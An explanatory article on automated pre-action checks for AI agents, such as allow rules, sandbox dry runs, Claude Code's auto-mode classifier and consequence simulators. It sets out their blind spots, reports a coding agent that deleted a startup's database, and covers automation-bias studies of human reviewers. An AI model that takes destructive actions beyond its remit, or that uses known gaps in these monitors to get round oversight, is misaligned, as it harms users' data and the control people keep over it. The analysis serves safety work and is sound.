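# Automated pre-action checks on AI agents treated as review or as proof of safety

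## What does a "no harm predicted" record say?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Each action is a tool call, a structured request such as "delete volume 7" sent to a file system, a browser or a cloud provider. Some tool calls do irreversible damage, so many developers run an automated test on proposed calls before they are executed. This test is a pre-action check, and the log entry it leaves when it finds no harm is a pass record. People may then treat the pass record as a substitute for human review of the action, or cite it as proof that the agent is safe.

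Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a storage volume (a block of disk space that a cloud provider rents out and attaches to servers). Before the deletion runs, a simulator predicts the state of the company's systems without the volume. It uses an inventory of services that omits a monthly billing job, which needs the volume. The simulator therefore finds no service that the deletion would harm and logs "simulated, no harm predicted". The engineer sees the entry and approves the deletion, and the billing job fails the next time it runs.

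The example is invented, but agents do make calls like this one. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), the cloud provider's interface let a single call wipe a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The provider later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

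The strength of a pass as evidence of safety depends a good deal on the kind of check that produced it. Roughly three kinds are in use: rules and dry runs, classifiers, and simulations of consequences.

### Rules and dry runs

A rule compares the proposed call with a list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules that allow a command, deny it or require the agent to ask the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software checks these rules first. The rules match the command as written, so their behaviour is easy to predict, but they don't predict what the command will do. A rule against deleting any volume tagged "production" would not block deletion of the billing volume if nobody had tagged it.

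In a dry run, the tool reports what the call would change without changing anything. For the storage volume, the report might give its name, its size and the servers attached to it at that moment. If the billing job attaches the volume only while it runs, then on most days of the month the dry run passes because it correctly finds no servers attached.

A more demanding variant runs the call in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and inspects the result. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with one model on a set of digital office workflows in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They scored the agent from 0 to 100 on how well it kept within its limits on tools, resources and information. The agent scored 76.8 with no check and 84.7 with sandbox feedback. Violations remained even though the sandbox showed each step's true effect, because the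 agent's later decisions could still undo what an earlier safe step had secured.

### Classifiers that read the proposed call

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here "allow" and "block". The best documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier handles approvals that would otherwise go to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which most actions never reached the classifier. A fixed allowlist let through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches. File edits inside the project directory also skipped the classifier, because version control lets people inspect them afterwards.

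The remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, went to a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, produced a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If the answer was "no", the action ran. If it was "yes", the model received the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, in a slower second stage meant to clear false alarms and whose answer was final. Reasoning therefore exists only for actions that the filter flagged. For an ordinary pass, the record contains only one token or an allowlist entry, so an auditor would find no reasoning that explains why the action was allowed.

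Anthropic also limited the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed tool outputs so that hostile text in a web page could not reach the classifier. These are good reasons, but Anthropic acknowledges a drawback. If the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the name came from a real query or the agent made it up. Similarly, if the agent had run a command to list every job using the storage volume, the classifier would have had to decide without the list, because the list would have been a tool output.

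The current version adds some context, including the project's standing instructions. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. The default block list in Anthropic's documentation covers deleting a stateful resource (one that holds data) that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. Auto mode would therefore probably stop the deletion in the example, since "free some disk space" names no volume. The engineer could then clear the block by naming the volume and telling the agent to delete it. A pass at that point is good evidence that the engineer authorised the deletion, but very little evidence about the billing job, because the classifier mostly has information about authorisation rather than consequences.

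Other classifiers use more context. The one in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its interface, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. It labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and allowed actions execute immediately. The added context helps with dangers visible in the interface, but a billing run due in three weeks is not visible there.

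### Models that predict the consequences

The simulator in the storage example belongs to the remaining sort, consequence simulation, in which the check predicts the state that an action would lead to and judges whether that state is harmful. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built such a check out of a language model, for agents that operate a computer. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a compact description of the current screen, the proposed action, the task, a set of safety policies, the agent's plan and its most recent steps (at most seven in the experiments).
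2. It writes two predictions in ordinary language. One describes what the screen will show right after the action. The other describes what the action will do to the task in the long run, for instance whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can reverse.
3. It compares both predictions with the policies and lists every policy that the action would violate, with an explanation.
4. A fixed formula turns the list of violated policies into a risk score, *r*.
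5. If *r* is no greater than a threshold *τ* that the developers set beforehand, the signal is PASS and the agent may act. Otherwise the model writes guidance and the agent proposes something else.

The score in step 4 depends only on the list of violated policies. If no policy describes a harm, that harm cannot raise the score, however well the model predicted it. Chen and colleagues partly cover this with a general policy against actions that stray from the task's goal, but deleting a large volume serves the goal of freeing disk space. In step 2, the model can only work from the state it receives and from general knowledge. It might guess that a forgotten job uses the volume, but nothing in its input would show this.

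The long-run prediction is also a single summary written in one pass, not a step-by-step forecast of the coming month. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because they consider step-by-step prediction unreliable over long sequences, and they concede that over-optimistic predictions may let long-term harm through.

In the developers' own tests of SafePred, the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99% on one benchmark and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), who presented a rival check in *DreamGuard*, ran SafePred on four other benchmarks and found that it flagged between 15% and 38% of the unsafe runs. These figures measure different things, and rivals have little incentive to get the best out of a competitor's system. Still, someone with a single pass record can't tell which result is closer to their own case.

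### What the record holds and what it lacks

Published designs differ in how much they record. DreamGuard computes one score for immediate danger and others for risk that builds up over a run, but the decision log in Lin and colleagues' algorithm keeps only the step number and the verdict (PASS, HOLD or BLOCK). SafePred's output has fields for the predicted change, the long-term impact, the violated policies and the risk score, though the list of violated policies is empty on a pass. It has no field for what the state description left out, and such a field would be hard to fill because the model would first have to detect the omission.

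Logs from commercial agents mainly cover the permission decision. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code can record how long a tool call waited for that decision, and it redacts the details of the call by default. For Cowork, another of its agent products, Anthropic documents one field for whether the decision was to accept or reject and another for its source, which may be a configuration setting, an automated script or the user. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, describes a similar event in Claude Code that separates automatic approvals from those by a user. An auditor can therefore find out whether a person made the decision, but no field in these descriptions shows whether that person examined the action before accepting it.

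For the storage volume, the line "simulated, no harm predicted" leaves out the following:

| What a reader of the record would need | What was true in the example |
|---|---|
| The state that the simulator modelled | An inventory of services without the billing job |
| How far ahead it predicted | Unstated, though the harm could be a month away |
| Which harms it covered | Harm to the services in the inventory |
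| How often it passes harmful actions | Unknown to the engineer |
| Whether anyone read the simulation | An approval, with no trace of what the engineer looked at |

The row on time matters because a pass record that covers "consequences" without saying how far ahead the model looked combines the model's better predictions with its worse ones. Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict risks in recorded agent runs, at distances from the current step to several steps ahead. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky steps when predicting beyond the current step. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most steps in a run are harmless, so a model that nearly always predicts "harmless" is nearly always right.

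### Four claims that people rest on the record

In the storage example, people might cite the same log entry for any of these claims:

- The check predicted no harm of the kinds it covers.
- The deletion is harmless.
- A person reviewed the deletion.
- The system, meaning the agent together with its checks and its operators, is acceptably safe.

If the log is accurate, the entry shows that the check predicted no listed harm. This describes the simulator's output, so it remains true after the billing run fails.

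"The deletion is harmless" is a claim about the company's systems, and in the example it is false. The pass was a false negative, or miss, because the check let a harmful action through. A pass can still be evidence that an action is harmless, but its strength depends on how often the check misses and how often the agent proposes something harmful. (For auto mode's original pipeline, Anthropic reported that the classifier let through 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions.) Even when a check has made agents safer overall, that is weak evidence that any particular prediction was right. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the predictions with irrelevant text, one agent's safety score was 3.5 points higher than with the real predictions, and its task completion was 10.5 points lower. At least part of the safety benefit in that test therefore came from something other than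 correct predictions.

Whether a person reviewed the deletion depends on what the engineer did before approving it. They may have searched for other users of the volume and found none, or they may have just read "no harm predicted" and clicked. The log looks the same either way. The quick click would reflect what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Agents can behave similarly. In one run that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without verifying anything further. Anthropic's documentation describes auto mode's classifier as a model that "reviews actions instead of you". That describes the product fairly, but an auditor who later finds the word "reviewed" in a log summary could easily think a person did the reviewing.

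The claim that the system is acceptably safe covers everything the agent may do in a stated use, including proposals that nobody has seen yet. Engineers in hazardous industries defend such claims in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. That evidence could include a pass record, as a fact about one action on one day, but the engineers would still have to show why such passes should be believed. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode is acceptably safe in this sense. Its documentation warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety", and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced the mode's extension to most subscribers, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Deleting a volume that the company's billing depends on would be such a change, but nobody involved knew that the deletion was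 high-stakes.

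## Do people look less carefully after an automated all-clear?

After reading "no harm predicted", the engineer in the storage example might skip the search for other users of the volume. Or they might search, notice something odd and dismiss it because the simulator found nothing. Psychologists have studied both reactions by giving people an automated aid that sometimes misses problems, mostly in experiments with simulated cockpits and mammograms (breast X-rays).

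In two experiments, people with an aid caught fewer of the problems it had missed than people without one. It is harder to tell whether they looked less carefully, because they may have looked just as hard but wanted more evidence before raising an alarm.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the cockpit comparison in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they gave half of 80 student volunteers a computer aid and the other half only their instruments. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

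Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press a button. For the aided group, a text display announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers had warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

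The silent events tested for errors of omission, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), and unaided students missed 0.18 of them (3%). The wrong instructions tested for errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions (65%), although the instruments contradicted every one.

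When a check wrongly passes an agent's action, the reviewer is mostly at risk of errors of omission. But a log line that reads "no harm predicted" is also a little like a wrong instruction, because it implies that the reviewer has nothing to do.

The aided students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44).

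Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six silent events. This number did not change significantly when students had a second crew member, were told to verify every message, saw the word "Verify" printed beside each message, or had a lesson about automation bias. The lesson did reduce errors of commission, from 3.84 of six under the normal training to 2.59. It isn't so surprising that "Verify" failed to prevent omissions, because it appeared only with messages and an omission begins with no message.

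These were students working for course credit, and no lives were at stake. But professional pilots can also trust automation too much. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert, then said on a questionnaire that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire. This is only indirect evidence about how people treat passes, because the alert was a false alarm rather than a false all-clear.

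### Mammograms that the aid failed to mark

Breast screening is closer to the review of agent actions. The reader (the professional who examines the mammogram) must decide whether an ambiguous case is one of the few harmful ones and, if so, recall the patient for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on the image for the reader.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British readers 60 cases along with the software's marks. Half the cases were cancers, and the researchers had chosen them so that the software failed on 20 of the 30. Readers did so badly on the cancers without marks that the researchers wondered whether those cancers were simply too hard to see. They therefore showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks. The shares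 of correct decisions were as follows:

| Type of case | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The cancers without marks are the closest equivalent of a false pass, and readers with the aid caught fewer than half as many of them as readers without it. Six experienced readers, who knew where each cancer was, helped the researchers identify six of the 30 as probably undetectable. With those six removed, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it. Case difficulty therefore explains part of the low scores, but most of the gap between aided and unaided readers remains.

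The main weakness is that different people read the cases in the two conditions, and the researchers could not assign them at random. The aided readers had also used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed roughly 30% of the cancers. Nobody told them that it missed two thirds of the cancers in the new set. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before.

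That earlier trial has a stronger design, because each of 50 readers judged the same 180 cases both with and without the aid. It found no significant average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and argued that the average had concealed two opposite effects. With the aid, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones.

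This analysis was exploratory. Povyakalo and colleagues divided readers into good and less good, and cancers into easy and difficult, after looking at the results, and one group has only six people. When they repeated the check on only the cancers the software had failed to mark correctly, they found no significant effect. The reanalysis is decent evidence that an aid can make good readers perform worse, but weaker evidence that the aid's failure to mark cancers was the cause.

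Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, drew a more favourable conclusion from about 10,000 screening mammograms, 315 of them from women with cancer. Their eight readers recalled 82% of the cancers that had a mark in the right place and only 15% of the rest. The software mostly marked cancers that were easier to see, so this gap is not clear evidence of extreme reliance on the marks. It correctly marked 80 of the 85 cancers that doctors had found at the original screening, but only 39 of those that doctors diagnosed later, many of which may have been barely visible at the time.

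Readers recalled 29 cancers that the software had not marked correctly, and Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that missing marks had not misled the readers. That seems right for those 29, but nobody can tell whether missing marks misled readers about the cancers they did not recall, because no group read the same films without the aid. These readers also examined each film before they saw the marks, which may have limited the software's influence.

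### Silence and an explicit "cancer absent"

Some pre-action checks interrupt a person only when they find a problem, while others also mark each action that passes. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested a similar difference in four experiments with 152 non-experts in total. After some training, each person looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added to a healthy image. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so it was correct for 67% of each group. Participants knew that it was sometimes wrong but not how often.

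| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on the other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as the miss rate for cancers the aid had not flagged minus the miss rate for cancers it had flagged. Both this difference and the average of the two rates were higher when every image carried a message. Together, these increases mean that people missed more of the unflagged cancers when the aid explicitly marked the image as clear than when it showed no message.

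Patterson and Kunar had predicted this, reasoning that people would be more likely to search the whole image without a recommendation and that "Cancer Absent" would give them a reason to stop. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured people's answers rather than where they looked, so they can't confirm that anyone stopped early.

In Experiment 2, participants missed more of the cancers that the aid had flagged than of those it had not, which is the opposite of over-reliance. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result. It lowers the measured average over-reliance for the silent designs, so it may account for part of the contrast between silence and an explicit all-clear.

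None of the four experiments had a condition without the aid. The images with no message in Experiments 1 and 2 can't serve as one, because participants knew that the aid gave a message when it suspected a cancer, so no message meant that it didn't suspect one. The results suggest that an explicit all-clear does more harm than no message, but they don't show how either compares with having no aid. They also come from a task in which 10% of images had a cancer, compared with less than 1% in real screening.

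The design in Experiment 1, which gave a definite warning on suspicious images and showed nothing on the others, had the fewest misses overall and no more false alarms than the other designs. If the result carries over from images to tool calls, printing "no harm predicted" beside every request for approval is a worse format than showing only warnings.

### Experience helps, but how much is unclear

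In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues studied 27 radiologists to test whether the effect is mostly limited to students and novices. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested grade for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

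*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by radiologists' experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These effects are very large, but they are limited evidence about all-clears. The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, and don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. They also cover wrong grades in general, not just the cases in which the supposed AI called a suspicious image harmless. And ten perfect suggestions followed by a 30% error rate is close to a worst case for judging how far to trust a tool.

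A smaller experiment found that an AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23.3% of the time with the marks and 63.3% without them. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both cases. This protective effect of experience was found only for false alarms, and each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

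In the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, by contrast, the most skilled readers lost the most. Skill isn't the same as years of experience, and six readers is a very small sample. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a senior engineer won't be misled by a false pass.

Checks built on language models might add to the problem, because some explain their predictions in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as a plausible concern that such language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but the review found no studies that tested this directly.

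### Attention, thresholds and rare targets

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss what the aid misses. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute these misses to people leaving the task to the aid and turning their attention to other things. People may also look as carefully as before but need stronger evidence before they act, so that a faint shadow that would have led to a recall now seems harmless. People also tend to miss rare targets even without an aid.

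Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can partly separate the first two. Let *H* be the share of cancers that a reader reports and *F* the share of healthy cases that the reader wrongly reports. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well a reader tells cancers from healthy cases, and a higher *c* means the reader wants more evidence before reporting anything. Readers who have stopped paying attention should lose sensitivity, while those who have only become stricter should keep it but catch fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms.

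In Patterson and Kunar's data, the main change was in participants' threshold for reporting a cancer. They were much less willing to report one on an image that the aid had not flagged, and this shift was greater when every image carried a message. Sensitivity did not differ significantly overall between flagged and unflagged images, although the difference varied with the wording and frequency of the messages.

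The figures from Alberdi and colleagues suggest something similar. On unmarked cases, readers with the aid recalled fewer cancers, but they also wrongly recalled fewer healthy women (6% against 12%). With all the readers pooled and the probably undetectable cancers left out, sensitivity is about 1.1 with the aid and 1.3 without it, and the threshold is about 1.0 with the aid and 0.5 without it. This calculation is rough because pooling ignores differences between readers, but in it the threshold changes more than sensitivity does.

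Alberdi and colleagues thought both things may have happened. Some readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. Others may have found an abnormality and then reinterpreted it as harmless because the software had not marked it. The software's makers had designed it to help readers find abnormalities, not to classify them, so they did not intend that second use.

The two measures don't cleanly separate the explanations. A reader who stops early also has fewer chances to mistake something innocent for a problem, so a shorter search can look like a stricter threshold. Eye tracking would help tell them apart.

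Inattention is a better explanation for the cockpit results. A gauge in its red zone is unambiguous, and Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did not respond to it at all. The students probably never noticed the events they missed. It's less clear where their attention had gone. If they had shifted it to the joystick task, their tracking should have improved, but Skitka found no significant improvement. The students with the aid also reported as much effort as those without it.

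The rare-target effect is partly a combination of the other two. Patterson and Kunar describe a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which people who seldom find a target end each search sooner and require more evidence before reporting one. An aid can cause this by itself, because it flags most of the targets and so leaves few among the unflagged cases. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, 10% of all images contained a cancer, but only about 5% of the unflagged ones did (10 of 190). A better aid would lower that share further.

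This is a problem for anyone who relies on a person to catch what a pre-action check misses. As the check improves, harmful actions become rarer among those it passes, and the reviewer is likely to become worse at spotting them. The check may still be well worth having, since fewer harmful actions reach the reviewer.

The rarity of cancers alone can't explain the gap that Alberdi and colleagues found, because both groups read the same cases. But the aided readers may have learned in the earlier trial to expect few cancers among unmarked cases.

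### When relying on the aid becomes an error

It can be perfectly rational to become stricter after an all-clear. Suppose a reader sees some evidence *x* in an image and wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. The reader should then report a cancer when:

P(*x* | cancer) / P(*x* | healthy) > (odds against cancer) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left side is the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely *x* would be if there were a cancer than if there were not. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, the odds against cancer were 9 to 1 before the aid gave its result. They rose to 18 to 1 for an unflagged image and fell to 4.5 to 1 for a flagged one. If both mistakes are equally bad, a reader should require evidence twice as strong after an all-clear as with no aid. Some cancers would go unreported as a result, even though the reader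 had made the best decisions available.

But how bad each error is matters as much as the odds. If a miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm, the right side comes to 1 for an unflagged image, and the reader should report anything that looks even slightly more like a cancer than like healthy tissue. Deleting the only copy of a company's data is probably much more than 18 times as bad as a few minutes' delay, so an engineer should be willing to stop a deletion that passed the check on fairly weak evidence.

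Aids also improve many decisions. In the cockpit experiment, aided students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and unaided students to 83.7. Aided students got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the aid is a clear improvement. It does more harm than good if mistakes on those 12 events are more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the others, which could easily happen if an aid fails mainly on unusual and dangerous cases.

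Radiologists can benefit too. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that 19 radiologists identified cancer in 32.2% of their readings of cancer cases without the aid and 42.1% with it. The share of other cases they wrongly recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The formulas above give a sensitivity of about 0.5 for the pooled figures, both with and without the aid. The aid seems to have made these radiologists readier to recall patients, rather than better at telling who had cancer. In screening, finding more cancers may still justify the extra recalls.

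People can also rely on an aid too little. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn about both automation bias and "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. A reviewer who ignored every pass would avoid automation bias but lose whatever information the check provided.

Missing more after an all-clear doesn't prove that people have reasoned badly. In the cockpit experiment they fairly clearly did make an error, because they had instruments that they knew to be perfectly accurate and could have checked at a glance. A radiologist has no such instrument and their own reading is fallible, so it makes sense to give some weight to a second opinion.

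How much weight a reader should give an all-clear depends on whether the aid's past record still applies. Alberdi and colleagues point out that the software marked so many healthy cases that the absence of marks could be more informative than their presence. In each set of 60 cases from the earlier trial, the unmarked cases included only one or two cancers and between six and eleven healthy cases. Readers had some reason, then, to learn to relax a little when they saw no marks. In the later set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, so the same habit became dangerous even though the software's output looked no different.

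A pre-action check can deteriorate in the same way when the agent starts to work on systems that the check's developers never tested, and the pass record will look the same as before. Relying on the check also becomes an error when someone counts the resulting approval as a separate check. An engineer who approves a routine deletion because the simulator passed it may be using their time sensibly, but the approval adds almost nothing to what the simulator found. An auditor who treats the two as independent has therefore counted the same evidence twice.

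## How well do people review AI agents' actions?

When an engineer relies on a simulator's pass, the protection the company loses depends on how often they would have stopped a harmful deletion without the simulator. Anthropic tested a similar situation in 2026, and participants stopped very few dangerous commands. In smaller studies by other researchers, reviewers also missed a lot, but how much they missed varied widely with what they could see and how often they expected trouble.

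### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode's classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment created only for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also measured how auto mode handled the same commands.

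The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

With so many testers, chance can't explain much of the refusal rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%. The decline over a session is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late. This is a fair test of fatigue if Anthropic chose the command's position at random, but it doesn't say whether it did. People who get through 50 prompts in a session may also tend to click quickly.

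Fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands in their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or seen no reason to care.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% it gave in its earlier description of auto mode. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

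They may well do so, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. Let *p* be the share of prompts that propose something harmful, *h* the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. Then:

Refusal rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 1% of the actions that people review are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all actions, which is more than Claude Code's users do. A good reviewer who refuses 90% of harmful actions and 2.1% of harmless ones would approve 97%, and so would a poor reviewer who refuses 13.6% of harmful actions and 2.9% of harmless ones.

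The approval rate is informative only if harmful proposed actions are common. If 10% of proposed actions were harmful, a 3% refusal rate would mean that users stopped at most 30% of the harmful ones. Nobody has published the actual percentage of proposed actions that are harmful in Claude Code. In an earlier test on 10,000 tool calls from employees' work, Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so the classifier's approval rate was probably higher than the users'.

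Users reject 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude presents for approval before it starts a task, so they don't approve every dialogue automatically. But a user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and asking for another takes little effort. A command that lists files involves no such design choice. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore partly reflects how much there is to disagree with.

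Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped reviewing, because a user who turns prompts off won't review the actions those prompts covered. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command can. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

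Some of these users probably decided that the prompts were not worth reading, and for some prompts they were right. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of users' files and judged that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking in 80, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the user can't see from the prompt.

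### How far the tester study reaches

The testers were not risking projects of their own. A developer whose company depends on a database might check a command that would delete it more carefully, so the figure could be higher than 13.6% for people with something at stake.

Higher stakes don't seem to guarantee closer review, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers who use coding agents, including 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports, and skipping close review can be sensible for a type of action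 that does little harm. Still, they are evidence against the idea that responsible engineers would naturally do much better than paid testers.

Anthropic also had a product decision at stake. It published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain who chose them, and outsiders would need those details to judge the test. If the commands resembled the examples on the classifier's block list, the test favoured the classifier. It is also unclear how skilled the testers were, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption.

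The most important omission for interpreting the results is how often testers refused ordinary prompts. Without it, nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity or threshold, the two measures from signal detection theory. A tester who never read the prompt looks the same in the results as one who read it, felt uneasy and approved it anyway.

Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest bias in the choice of commands to reverse. Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their projects and habits. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence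 of cause and effect than the tester study, but it covers real projects.

For the engineer in the storage example, the most important limitation is that testers saw an ordinary permission prompt without the classifier's verdict. The study therefore measures how well people review actions unaided, and perhaps how they tire of doing so. It contains no evidence about whether seeing "no harm predicted" would have made them less careful.

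### Giving reviewers better evidence

When people see more information, they can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about actions that an agent proposed. Half the proposals broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request didn't show that the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows.

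Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

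Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts, whether as a consequence statement or a plain log. After adjustment, reviewers did 7.9 percentage points better with the consequence statement than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference may not be real. When violations depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each display.

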